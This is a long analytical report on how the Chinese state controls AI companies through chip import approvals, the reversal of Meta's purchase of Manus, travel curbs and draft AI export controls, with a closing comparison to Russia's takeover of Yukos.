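Official favour also brought supervision. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, the authorities in its home province, Zhejiang, reportedly screened investors before they could meet its managers and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees faced travel curbs. By September 2026 the internet regulator was reportedly investigating DeepSeek, whose head, Liang, had been a guest of the leadership.

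In mid-2026 The Cairo Review called this approach "state steering". In policy documents, officials promised AI companies talent, computing power and better pay for researchers, but they kept control of the permissions the companies needed. E-commerce companies got similar treatment. The government reportedly pressed JD.com to buy exporters' goods and sell them in China, and regulators fined Trip.com in July 2026.

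### Retreat or proof of subordination

The return of the entrepreneurs was partly a retreat by the leadership, which had found that the crackdown hurt investment and employment. It made concessions on matters it cared about. It loosened its draft rules for generative AI, and Xi publicly honoured Jack Ma, whom officials had humbled. If obedience had been the only aim, the state could have left Ma in obscurity and lost nothing.

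The terms of the return, though, suggest that subordination had worked. You Chuanman, a law lecturer in Singapore, called the new line an "enabling policy" rather than a complete reversal, and few observers expected the pre-2020 freedoms to return. The state kept its board seats and algorithm registry. The entrepreneurs it honoured most were building chips, cars and robots that it wanted. Alibaba also regained favour after turning to AI, although it had strong commercial reasons to do so and might have made the same choice without pressure.

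The two readings are compatible if the state stopped using its power in some ways but kept all of it. Companies as a group gained bargaining strength because the economy needed them, but no single company gained the ability to refuse an order. A founder who fell out with the leadership in 2026 would have had little more protection than Ma had in 2020. Ma's silence at the meeting is weak evidence for either reading, since he was not on the list of speakers. If a founder openly criticised a regulator and kept both his company and his liberty, that would be much better evidence of a lasting retreat.

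## Who decides which chips Chinese AI firms buy

Xi Jinping courted entrepreneurs in 2025 but did not let them choose their own chips. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 processor, which Chinese AI developers badly wanted, to approved buyers in China. Eleven months later about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent had the money and American permission to buy the chips, but by August each had reportedly received only about 10,000.

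### Why chips are easy to control

Compute, the processing power behind AI, comes mostly from specialised chips. Developers need it for training (running huge amounts of data through a model to build it) and inference (running the finished model to answer users). Training is harder to do with poor equipment because thousands of chips have to work on the same model at once and constantly exchange results. One data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

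A government can stop chips at the border far more easily than ideas or software. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* judged the main software frameworks for building models to be out of reach of export controls because they are free to download. Advanced chips, by contrast, come in a few well-known types from very few factories. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200. A competitor would need its own supply of several items listed in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, including specialised chemicals, etching and lithography machines, design software and packaging technology.

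Developers also have to keep buying new chips to stay competitive. The H200 was the most powerful AI chip on the market until late 2024, but by August 2026 it was at least two generations behind Nvidia's best. A company that loses access to new chips can keep using its old ones, so the effect of a cut-off grows gradually.

### Two permissions for one chip

Selling an H200 to a Chinese firm requires an American export licence and Chinese approval. Until January 2026, American officials refused such licences by default. Since 15 January they have decided case by case, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains. The buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s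 H200* (2026). Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns* reports that China may receive no more than half the volume Nvidia sells in the United States. The chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the American government can collect a 25% tariff.

The Information reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the US Commerce Department, pushed staff to approve H200 licences, sometimes over other agencies' objections (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*).

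On the Chinese side, the NDRC, the state planning agency, reviews each order, and customs officers enforce the result. The industry ministry and the CAC, the internet regulator, have also told companies what they may buy. The two governments were rarely open to the same chip at the same time:

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| April–August 2025 | Restricted Nvidia's H20 chip, then allowed sales again | Discouraged companies from using the H20 |
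| September 2025 | Permitted the RTX Pro 6000D | Told companies to stop testing and ordering it |
| January 2026 | Began case-by-case licensing of the H200 on the 15th | Customs told shipping agents that the H200 could not enter |
| Late January 2026 | No change | Approved more than 400,000 H200s for three companies, with conditions |
| May 2026 | Had cleared about ten Chinese buyers | No deliveries |
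| July 2026 | Reported "very few" H200s shipped | Planned to admit fewer than 200,000 |
| August 2026 | No change | Let in about 10,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent |
| September 2026 | Permitted the RTX PRO 5500 | Signalled that it might allow some purchases |
| November 2026 | Issued new export rules; Nvidia stopped shipping H200s | Still withheld approval for large imports |

### From 400,000 approvals to 10,000 chips

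The H20 was a weakened chip that Nvidia designed so that it could sell to China under American rules. In the summer of 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the chip, which the company denied. Bloomberg then reported that officials were discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to drop the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip made for the Chinese market, although several companies had planned to order tens of thousands. These chips were weak enough for domestic products to replace, and by early 2026 Huawei had AI chips that rivalled the H20.

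The H200 was a harder case because it performs roughly six times as well as the H20, according to TRT World's *China approves first Nvidia H200 chip imports as Beijing recalibrates AI policy* (2026). Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s when customs blocked the chip in January. Later that month, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was visiting China, officials approved more than 400,000 for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

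The approval led to almost no sales. Officials were still deciding the conditions, and one person told Reuters that the licences were too restrictive for customers to turn into orders, according to The Standard. In May, Nvidia said that it had earned no revenue from H200s in China and did not know whether Beijing would let any in. In July, Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were tiny, Shepardson and Freifeld reported.

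That month The Information reported a new plan to let Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and other large developers import fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, less than half what they had requested early in the year. This was still a lot of computing power for Chinese developers. If one H200 does the work of six H20s, 200,000 would match 1.2 million H20s, and MERICS put Nvidia's 2024 H20 sales in China at just over a million. The consultancy Trivium China, in *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026), declined to treat the plan as settled until chips and money changed hands.

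Its caution was justified. ByteDance and Tencent received 10,000 chips each in August, and Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) said a few other companies might soon get similar amounts. By November, "several" large internet companies had about 10,000 each. If "several" means five, 50,000 chips had arrived through official channels, a quarter of the July ceiling and an eighth of the January approvals.

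Nvidia reported selling US$2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the three months to 25 October, which seems to contradict such small deliveries. But those sales were far too small to account for the 600,000 chips reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong. They would come to US$4,000 per chip, about a third of the price of a much weaker Nvidia card. Probably either customers had not paid for most of the stockpile, or the figure of 600,000, which came from two unnamed people, was too high.

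On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, gave no reason. Washington had issued new export rules a day earlier, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), but Nvidia did not publicly connect the two. It is unclear what will happen to the chips already in Hong Kong.

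### How one company's request would go

Suppose a Chinese developer with a popular chatbot wants 50,000 H200s to train its next model. The figures in this example are invented, but the steps follow the reported rules as they stood before Nvidia stopped shipping:

1. The developer sets up the customer screening that Washington requires, and Nvidia obtains an American licence. The United States has reportedly cleared some buyers for up to 100,000 chips each, so 50,000 is within the limit.
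2. The developer tells Chinese officials how many chips it wants and why. It also has to explain why a Chinese chip would not do, according to Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*.
3. The NDRC reviews the order and allows 10,000 chips into the mainland. The developer may keep the other 40,000 in Hong Kong, which lies outside the mainland's customs border, and its engineers can use them remotely.
4. Customs clears the 10,000. The developer may use them only for training and only on public data. It has to answer its users' questions with Chinese chips.

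The data rule could burden chatbot developers, because they use records of what users ask and which answers they like to improve their products. These records count as customer information, so the company would have to process them on Chinese chips. Nobody has reported how officials check this. They could count the servers in a data centre fairly easily, but they would need inspections or the company's own records to find out what data the servers had processed.

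Powering the chips in Hong Kong is a practical problem. Each H200 draws about 700 watts, so 40,000 need 28 megawatts before cooling. Hong Kong's data centres have a total capacity of about 581 megawatts, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026). The whole stockpile of 600,000 would need 420 megawatts, nearly three-quarters of that capacity. Other customers presumably already use most of it.

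The developer could refuse the conditions, but then it would get no chips. If it accepts them, it will have to apply again for more chips, and officials can look at how it behaved in the meantime.

### Huawei's chips and the compute gap

Officials want companies to buy Chinese chips instead, especially Huawei's Ascend line. In early 2026 they discussed requiring each company to buy domestic chips in a set ratio to its H200s. The state has also spent heavily on chip production. The third phase of its "Big Fund" for chips has 340 billion yuan. One of the main beneficiaries of the earlier phases was SMIC, which as of spring 2025 was the only Chinese manufacturer able to make advanced AI chips.

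MERICS, a German research institute, described three obstacles that Huawei faced in 2025. First, American rules barred it from using TSMC's factories, so it depended on SMIC. Huawei had access to up to 70% of SMIC's advanced capacity, and other Chinese designers competed for the rest. Second, it lacked a domestic source of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough for large models. Third, its software was unreliable, and the chips often crashed. Most developers write their models for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and moving to Huawei's equivalent, CANN, took extra work. DeepSeek considered the Ascend 910C, then Huawei's best AI chip, inadequate for training. In 2024 Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips, a fifth of Nvidia's H20 sales in China, even though its chips were cheaper.

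Huawei's chips were better suited to inference than to training. By spring 2025 they could run a full version of DeepSeek's model, and DeepSeek later adapted its V4 models to them. Chips that serve many separate users don't have to be as closely coordinated as chips that train one model, so using weaker chips is less of a handicap for inference. Chinese rules likewise reserve H200s for training.

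Chinese manufacturers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. MERICS reported that some of their server-scale machines rivalled Nvidia's in 2025 but needed significantly more chips and power. China has abundant, subsidised energy to supply the power, but extra chips are harder to get because Chinese designers are competing for SMIC's limited capacity. Alibaba instead developed a way to train one model on a mix of foreign and domestic chips. Even with the imports planned in July 2026, Trivium China expected Chinese developers to remain short of computing power compared with their American competitors.

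### What the shortage costs and how companies get round it

The price of smuggled or resold chips gives a rough idea of what companies would pay to avoid the restrictions. At the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. That is at least 750,000 yuan per chip, including its share of the server. Servers with Blackwell chips, which Washington does not let Nvidia sell to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Small quantities of H200s reached the mainland through intermediaries. But only one person reported these prices, and they reflect American limits as well as Chinese ones.

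Companies also turned to weaker chips. In September the industry ministry signalled that it might let some of them buy the RTX PRO 5500, a card for professional workstations, according to Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*. By 20 October ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million at about US$11,400 each, BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) reported. Chinese orders totalled more than six million. The main obstacle to these purchases was production, since Nvidia expected to make at most three million of the chips worldwide in 2027. One person said buyers might get 5% to 10% of what they had asked for. Two weeks later, Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) put expected deliveries by early 2027 at tens of thousands, about 1% of the orders. Companies may have ordered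 more than they needed because they expected to receive only a fraction, so six million is a poor measure of real demand.

The most important way round Beijing's restrictions was to put the chips abroad. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia, for example, could buy Nvidia's best processors for a local data centre, and engineers in China could use them over the internet. The chips would not enter China, so they would avoid customs and the NDRC's import review. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing a rule on chip exports, which left it unclear whether such subsidiaries needed American licences. An industry source told Reuters that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in this way, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*. The South China Morning Post's *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments*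 listed Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips, both newer than the H200, among those at issue.

On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences. Quartz (2026) reported that the department said this had been the rule since 2023. Data centres that already had the chips could keep using them. A Chinese company could also rent computing time from a foreign owner instead of buying chips, but it would then depend on a supplier that has to obey American law.

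Overseas compute therefore gives a company some freedom from Chinese officials but exposes it more to American ones. Chinese officials can still restrict the data it sends abroad, and since June 2026 they have also been able to review the money, technology and staff it moves there.

### Control of companies or support for chipmakers

Most of the evidence suggests that officials restricted Nvidia's chips mainly to help Chinese chipmakers. They objected most firmly to the chips Huawei could replace and made exceptions for training, where Huawei could not replace them. Trivium China described the July plan as "just enough": domestic chipmakers would keep the inference market, while developers could go on training. Analysts quoted by Feng also saw the plan as a way to give chipmakers more time, and FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours stricter export controls, reached much the same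 conclusion. Security was another stated concern, consistent with the ban on processing customer data with H200s.

Officials do not seem to have used chip allocations to discipline particular companies. If they had, the amounts would probably have depended on which companies were in favour, but ByteDance and Tencent each got about 10,000 chips, and so, apparently, did the others that received any. Officials named DeepSeek among the intended buyers in July, the same month the state AI fund appeared on its shareholder register. No report describes officials withholding chips to punish a company. But the decisions are not public, and a company that lost its allocation after a quarrel would have little reason to say so.

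Whatever their purpose, the restrictions give officials leverage over AI developers. Case-by-case review lets officials reward or punish a company without changing any rule, and developers who will need more chips next year have reason to avoid displeasing them now. The companies' behaviour is consistent with this. They dropped the RTX Pro 6000D when told to. In 2026 they lobbied, queued, bought abroad or paid black-market prices, but none is known to have openly challenged the restrictions.

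The policy's purpose matters more for how long the leverage lasts and how freely officials can use it. Chip shortages slow the companies that Beijing wants to see compete with American developers, so officials who care about AI progress have a reason to loosen the limits, as they did slightly in July. A policy meant to help Huawei should also become less necessary as Huawei improves. By then, though, developers would have adapted their models to Ascend chips and would depend on a manufacturer that a state fund helped build, so officials would no longer need customs to ration their compute.

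## Keeping AI companies, researchers and models in China

Founders who are short of chips or at odds with Chinese regulators can try to move their companies abroad. Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders, moved to Singapore in mid-2025 and sold itself to the American company Meta that December for more than US$2 billion. In April 2026 the NDRC, China's state planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the sale, and in August Manus announced it was becoming independent again. In 2026 officials also restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff and proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

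### How Manus left China

Manus is an agent, a program that carries out whole tasks, such as market research, by browsing the web, writing code and using other software. Engineers at the Beijing company Butterfly Effect developed the early version, and the founders set up a Singapore company around 2023, according to a legal analysis published by Chambers. The product appeared in March 2025, soon after DeepSeek's breakthrough, when Chinese investors were looking for the next success. Resellers asked tens of thousands of yuan for an invitation code, as 宋 (2026) reported in *Manus独立了，却错过了Agent窗口期*.

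That spring the American venture firm Benchmark led a US$75 million investment in Manus. A few months later the company moved its headquarters to Singapore and laid off most of its roughly 120 employees in China. It also removed its Chinese online presence, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and its subscriptions were bringing in more than US$100 million a year.

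Manus announced on 29 December that it was joining Meta. Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026).

### The legal basis for the order

Ten days after the announcement, China's commerce ministry said it would check the deal against the rules on export controls, technology transfer, overseas investment, data and acquisitions. The order of 27 April came instead from an office inside the NDRC that reviews foreign investment for threats to national security, and it relied on none of those rules. The office gave no reasons, and in one line it prohibited the foreign acquisition of Manus and required the parties to withdraw, without naming Meta, as ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* reported.

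Chambers reconstructs the likely argument:

1. China's Foreign Investment Law covers investments that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly".
2. Review rules in force since 2021 apply when a foreign investor gains actual control of a business in "key technologies" or important internet services.
3. The order refers to the "Manus project", not to shares in a Singapore company. The project began in Beijing with a Chinese team, so officials could treat its sale as an indirect investment in China.
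4. If officials find a threat to national security after a deal has closed, the parties must dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation.

The third step is the most doubtful, because officials never said which people, technology or companies made up the "project". *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) describes the principle as substance over form. Companies cannot easily plan around this principle, since nobody has said how strong a connection with China is enough for it to apply. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks the decision was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase of a Chinese AI company under the 2021 rules.

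Manus and Meta also could not have challenged the order in a Chinese court, because the Foreign Investment Law makes security-review decisions final. Companies therefore have to bargain before the decision, when they can explain the deal, change its terms or accept conditions. Chambers infers that officials and the companies probably held such talks and failed to agree, but the order does not mention any.

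The case that Manus had exported technology illegally was weaker. China's export list included some AI technology, but among AI interfaces it covered only those designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages. It is unclear whether anything Manus took to Singapore was on the list.

### What Beijing could still reach

Manus had moved its headquarters, but its founders still had ties to China. Xiao Hong, the chief founder, owned 28% of the Beijing company in early 2025. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave the country. According to Chambers, the newspaper described this as guidance rather than a formal exit ban. A week later, the commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

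Officials could also investigate what the company had done before it left. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that three unnamed people told Reuters China had opened inquiries into whether Manus and other start-ups that moved abroad had broken export control laws. The founders could still be held liable for earlier transfers after moving to Singapore, and the inquiries gave them a personal reason to cooperate even if the export case was weak.

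Meta was harder for Beijing to pressure, and its reasons for complying are less clear. It had bought a team as well as a product, and the team would have been worth much less if its leaders could not leave China. By early June, Meta had barred Manus staff from its internal data systems and told its own employees not to start any more projects on Manus, as Stan (2026) reported in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*.

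The order came four months after the sale, and Manus announced its independence three and a half months later. Officials took only a day to halt Ant's share sale, but no shares had changed hands yet.

### Who paid for the reversal

In June the founders were trying to raise US$1 billion to buy Manus back. Tencent, the Chinese venture firm ZhenFund and other earlier backers eventually bought it from Meta, according to 宋. The terms are not public, so it is unclear how much of its money Meta recovered.

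Manus lost time as well as a rich owner when its deal with Meta unwound. 宋 argues that during the eight months after the sale, the large model developers built agents into their own products and free software made agents easier to create. Some customers had to back up their work before Manus deleted data created since 29 December. The company attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements in "specific jurisdictions", according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026).

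The Chinese state kept Manus out of American ownership but did not bring the company back to China. TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that by September the founding team was running the company independently and still serving users around the world. But Tencent is one of its backers, so Manus now depends partly on a company that Chinese regulators can punish.

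Commentators disagree about how much technology the order protected. Zhou says that Manus's value reportedly lay in advanced algorithms and a system for coordinating several models, developed largely in China. 宋 says that Manus relied on other companies' models and open-source software, that competitors could copy its framework fairly easily, and that its main asset was its early fame. If 宋 is right, the order was more useful as a warning than as a way to protect secret technology. Chambers also sees it partly as a warning to founders who build a product with Chinese engineers, data and cheap electricity and then sell it to an American company.

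### Travel approval and exit bans

Engineers can still take what they know to a foreign employer after the state blocks a sale. In July 2026 the State Council published new rules on leaving and entering the country, effective 15 September. People who break technology import and export rules may be unable to leave China, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

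Separately, Bloomberg reported on 28 September that officials were expanding a system of travel approval for leading AI staff at private companies. Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the report, says that some staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek had needed permission to go abroad since earlier in the year. The expanded system also covered founders of well-known start-ups and heads of companies in strategic fields. The two sets of restrictions differ in both content and evidence:

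| | Published rules | Reported approval system |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Among others, citizens who break export or technology-transfer rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security | Some founders, executives and leading AI and chip staff |
| What officials can do | Stop the person from leaving China | Require permission before a trip |
| How long it lasts | Six months to three years after return, for illegal activities abroad | Unknown |
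| Families | Not among the grounds in either news account | Some spouses and children need permission even for short trips |
| Evidence | An official regulation | Unnamed people |

The published rules punish conduct, although they define it loosely. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that they gave officials a "wide remit" and that only actual cases would show outsiders how officials used it. The reported approval system goes further by covering engineers who have broken no rule. China has long had similar controls for executives of state companies and for researchers in sensitive fields. The reported system extends them to private companies, restricting a DeepSeek engineer's travel much like a weapons scientist's.

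Bloomberg's sources did not describe a complete travel ban, and it is unclear how many families need permission. There is no evidence that the Manus sale directly caused the extension to relatives. Even a limited family rule could be effective, because a founder who travels abroad has a strong reason to return if the rest of the family cannot leave without approval.

### What counts as exporting a model

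Controlling AI models is harder because Chinese companies want foreigners to use them. In June and early July 2026, the commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and other companies to discuss limiting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Unnamed people who described the meetings to Reuters said officials discussed both closed models and open ones, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. One of them said officials also discussed making it a national security offence to leak or steal AI technology.

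At a roundtable in May, Chinese legal experts had proposed sorting open-source AI into levels. Developers of basic tools would only have to file details with the authorities, more advanced technology would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China or remain unreleased. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary, according to The Straits Times. Neither the roundtable nor the meetings produced binding rules.

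The draft that the commerce and science ministries published on 16 October was milder. It would add 40 technologies to China's export control list, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. It would ban the export of 14 and require a licence for the other 26. The bans would cover large models trained on the country's most sensitive data and agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). They would also cover software that uses AI to write and alter malicious code, while AI tools that help find security flaws would need a licence.

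For models in the restricted category, the important question is whether the technology itself leaves China. The Ministry of Commerce (2026) explained the difference in published answers to reporters:

| How a restricted model reaches people abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API (a connection that lets other software send it requests), a website, an app or an online software service | Not a technology export |
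| As a small version that runs on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
| As a new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| On the Chinese company's own cloud servers abroad | An export, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| On a foreign customer's servers | An export that needs a licence |

Alibaba would need an export licence to install a restricted model in, for example, a German bank's own data centre, because the bank would then hold a copy of the weights. It would not need one if the bank's software sent questions to Alibaba over the internet and received only the answers. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would stay outside the controls. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

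The ministry also said it had consulted major companies before publishing the draft. The companies may have talked officials out of stricter limits, as Baidu and others had done with the 2023 rule on training data. But the July reports described options under discussion, so officials may never have settled on anything stricter.

### Registration before the rules are final

Until the final list appears, the October announcement requires companies to register with the commerce ministry before they export any technology on the draft list. This requirement took effect immediately, and companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. It covers transferring ownership abroad, licensing technology for use abroad, and any change that puts a foreigner in control of the technology's Chinese owner. It also applies to exports already under way. A company following Manus's path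 might therefore have to notify officials before moving its technology to Singapore, while its people and computers were still in China.

On 22 October a social media account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek, so the registration did not open a new market to it. Its effect was to give officials a record of what the company planned to release. The two companies had completed the process within six days of the announcement, which suggests that they saw little to gain from resisting a light procedure.

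Public consultation closed on 15 November, the date given in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministries do not appear to have published a final list by early December, which would leave the temporary registration rule in force. The licensing terms above are still proposals.

### Foreign money and the route to a sale

Officials have also been restricting the kinds of deals and company structures that Manus used. They intervened in the Manus case after the company had moved and found a buyer, but the June 2026 rules on overseas investment let them step in earlier, when founders first transfer money, technology or staff abroad.

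Limits on who may fund Chinese AI start-ups are much less certain. One person told Reuters that officials raised the idea at the summer meetings. No proposal has appeared, and it is unknown whether officials meant American investors, all foreign investors or some other group.

The securities regulator, already less tolerant of offshore parent companies, is steering firms towards listing their mainland company directly in Hong Kong, according to the law firm Withers. A company that lists this way can still raise foreign money, but its founders have no offshore parent to sell to a foreign buyer such as Meta. Zhou advises founders and investors to stop assuming they can sell to a foreign technology company at a high price. Investors who take that advice will presumably pay less for stakes in Chinese start-ups, or insist that founders set them up elsewhere.

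### Keeping secrets and keeping founders

The pattern of controls suggests that officials mainly want to stop know-how from reaching the United States. Open-source releases let American companies download a model's weights, but the engineers and most of what they learned while building it stay in China. Foreigners who buy the whole company or hire its engineers get that knowledge too. Officials therefore restrict company sales, relocations and travel most tightly, while still letting Chinese companies win customers abroad. The US government also worried about leakage, and in June it briefly barred foreigners from Anthropic's strongest models.

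Whatever their purpose, the measures also leave founders with fewer alternatives to obedience. In 2024, an AI company founder who refused a regulator's order to withdraw a product might have moved the engineers to Singapore, raised American money and looked for a foreign buyer. By late 2026, the engineers might need permission to travel, transferring technology could require registration and review, and the NDRC could undo the sale. The company could still serve foreign customers online from China, but regulators could shut down its operations there. Officials are not known to have refused anyone permission to travel as punishment for an unrelated dispute, but a founder would have to consider that they could.

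The main objection to such controls is that they drive talented people out earlier. For example, if joining DeepSeek means asking permission for every foreign trip, and perhaps for a spouse's trips as well, a new graduate who could also join a laboratory in California may leave before learning anything that officials consider sensitive. According to Newtalk, Bloomberg made a similar point about engineers having to choose early in their careers.

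The objection is plausible, but emigration figures can't yet confirm it because the family restrictions became public only in late September 2026. The state benefits immediately, because the people it most wants to keep already work at these companies. The harm would come later and be harder to see, as graduates turned down jobs in China and founders registered their companies abroad before hiring anyone in Beijing. The NDRC would also have much weaker grounds for blocking the sale of a company that had never done any work in China.

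## Yukos, the Ritz-Carlton and other rulers who subdued tycoons

Other governments have treated tycoons more harshly than China treated Jack Ma. In October 2003 Russian agents arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, Russia's richest man, and state companies ended up with most of his oil company, Yukos. In November 2017 the Saudi authorities confined princes, ministers and businessmen in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh, and many had to hand over assets to be released. China also detained two leading financiers in 2017 and later imprisoned them. But rulers have not always managed to control tycoons or private armies. Bankers shaped Russia's government in the 1990s, a billionaire took power in Georgia in 2012, and a private army came within about 200 kilometres of Moscow in June 2023.

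### Khodorkovsky's challenge to Putin

Khodorkovsky's bank gained control of Yukos in 1995, when the Russian government sold some of its best companies cheaply to a few bankers. By 2002 Yukos was the country's largest oil company. According to Kravtsova's *10 Years on, Khodorkovsky's Arrest Called a Turning Point in History* (2013), the company's former finance chief said that Khodorkovsky often met President Vladimir Putin to discuss legislation and meant to support him.

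The two men clashed in February 2003, when Khodorkovsky accused the state oil company Rosneft of corruption at a meeting that Putin attended. Putin retorted that Yukos did not pay its taxes transparently. In April Khodorkovsky said he would finance two liberal parties, Yabloko and the Union of Right Forces, in that December's parliamentary election. In May a think tank accused Yukos's leaders of plotting to turn Russia into a parliamentary republic, and a newspaper published its report under the headline "Oligarchs Plan Coup in Russia". An analysis from PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, also mentions an alleged gift of US$70 million to the Communists, which the party denied receiving.

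Police arrested Khodorkovsky's business partner, Platon Lebedev, in July. Khodorkovsky still toured the regions. According to a liberal politician quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Jailed Tycoon Claims Abuses by the Kremlin*, he planned to tell every audience to vote for the two liberal parties. On 25 October security agents handcuffed him on a chartered jet in Novosibirsk. He was convicted of fraud and tax evasion, and later of embezzlement, and spent ten years in custody until Putin pardoned him in December 2013.

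Khodorkovsky's funding of political parties is the usual explanation for his arrest, but it is less convincing if Putin had approved the donations, including those to the Communists, as an August 2003 article from the Carnegie Endowment (2003) argued. Mikhail Kasyanov, prime minister at the time, later testified that Putin had complained about Khodorkovsky funding the Communists without permission, according to The Moscow Times' *Kasyanov Testifies Yukos Case Is Political*. If Kasyanov is right, Putin could tolerate tycoons funding parties as long as they did not choose the parties themselves. Officials around Rosneft also had the simpler motive of wanting Yukos's oil.

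### How tax bills became a takeover

The state never formally nationalised Yukos. It used tax law, bailiffs and an auction, in steps that the European Court of Human Rights set out in a 2011 judgment, reproduced on the legal site lagen.nu:

1. The tax ministry reopened Yukos's returns for 2000 to 2003. Yukos had sold oil at low prices to trading companies in low-tax regions such as Mordovia, and these passed their profits back to a Yukos fund. The ministry called the traders shams and charged Yukos the missing tax, plus interest and penalties.
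2. It gave Yukos one day to pay the bill for 2002, about 193 billion roubles, and one day to pay the bill for 2003. The government pointed out that other taxpayers had also received one-day deadlines, but its largest example was a bill of 73 million roubles.
3. The courts refused to suspend collection. Yukos's debt stood at US$7.1 billion on 18 November 2004 and US$12.4 billion a month later.
4. Yukos asked to sell its minor assets first. The bailiffs instead chose Yuganskneftegaz, its main production unit.

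The auction took place on 19 December 2004. Yukos had filed for bankruptcy in Texas five days earlier, and a judge there had barred the expected buyer, a subsidiary of the state gas company Gazprom, from taking part. The subsidiary's representatives came but did not bid. Baikalfinansgrup, an obscure company, was the only bidder and paid US$9.4 billion for 76.79% of Yuganskneftegaz. Rosneft bought Baikalfinansgrup within days.

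Dresdner Bank's valuation for the bailiffs implied that this stake was worth between US$12.1 billion and US$14.1 billion, before deducting tax claims against the unit. The discount was between 22% and 33% by the state's valuation. Newspapers have reported a discount of more than 60%, which would require a much higher estimate of the unit's value.

Rosneft then bought a debt that Yukos owed to foreign banks and took their place as a creditor in its bankruptcy. In 2007 the receiver sold Yukos's remaining assets for about US$33 billion, and the company ceased to exist that November.

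The tax claims had some substance. Yukos's auditor had privately warned its managers that the payments into the fund broke Russian law. Most large Russian companies had something similar to hide, so the state could use tax law against whichever of them it chose.

### A US$65 billion debt and US$1.9 million collected

Companies that had held 70.5% of Yukos sued Russia under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. In July 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague found that Russia had acted "under the guise of taxation" to bankrupt Yukos and remove a potential political competitor, according to IISD's *Yukos v. Russia*. The tribunal put the damages at US$66.7 billion but awarded US$50 billion, a quarter less, because the shareholders had abused tax rules.

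The European Court of Human Rights was more cautious about motive. It found that Russia had violated Yukos's rights to a fair trial and to its property, and it awarded the shareholders more than €1.8 billion in a separate 2014 decision. But it required a high standard of proof for the charge that Russia had used the tax case for an ulterior purpose, and it did not find that charge proven.

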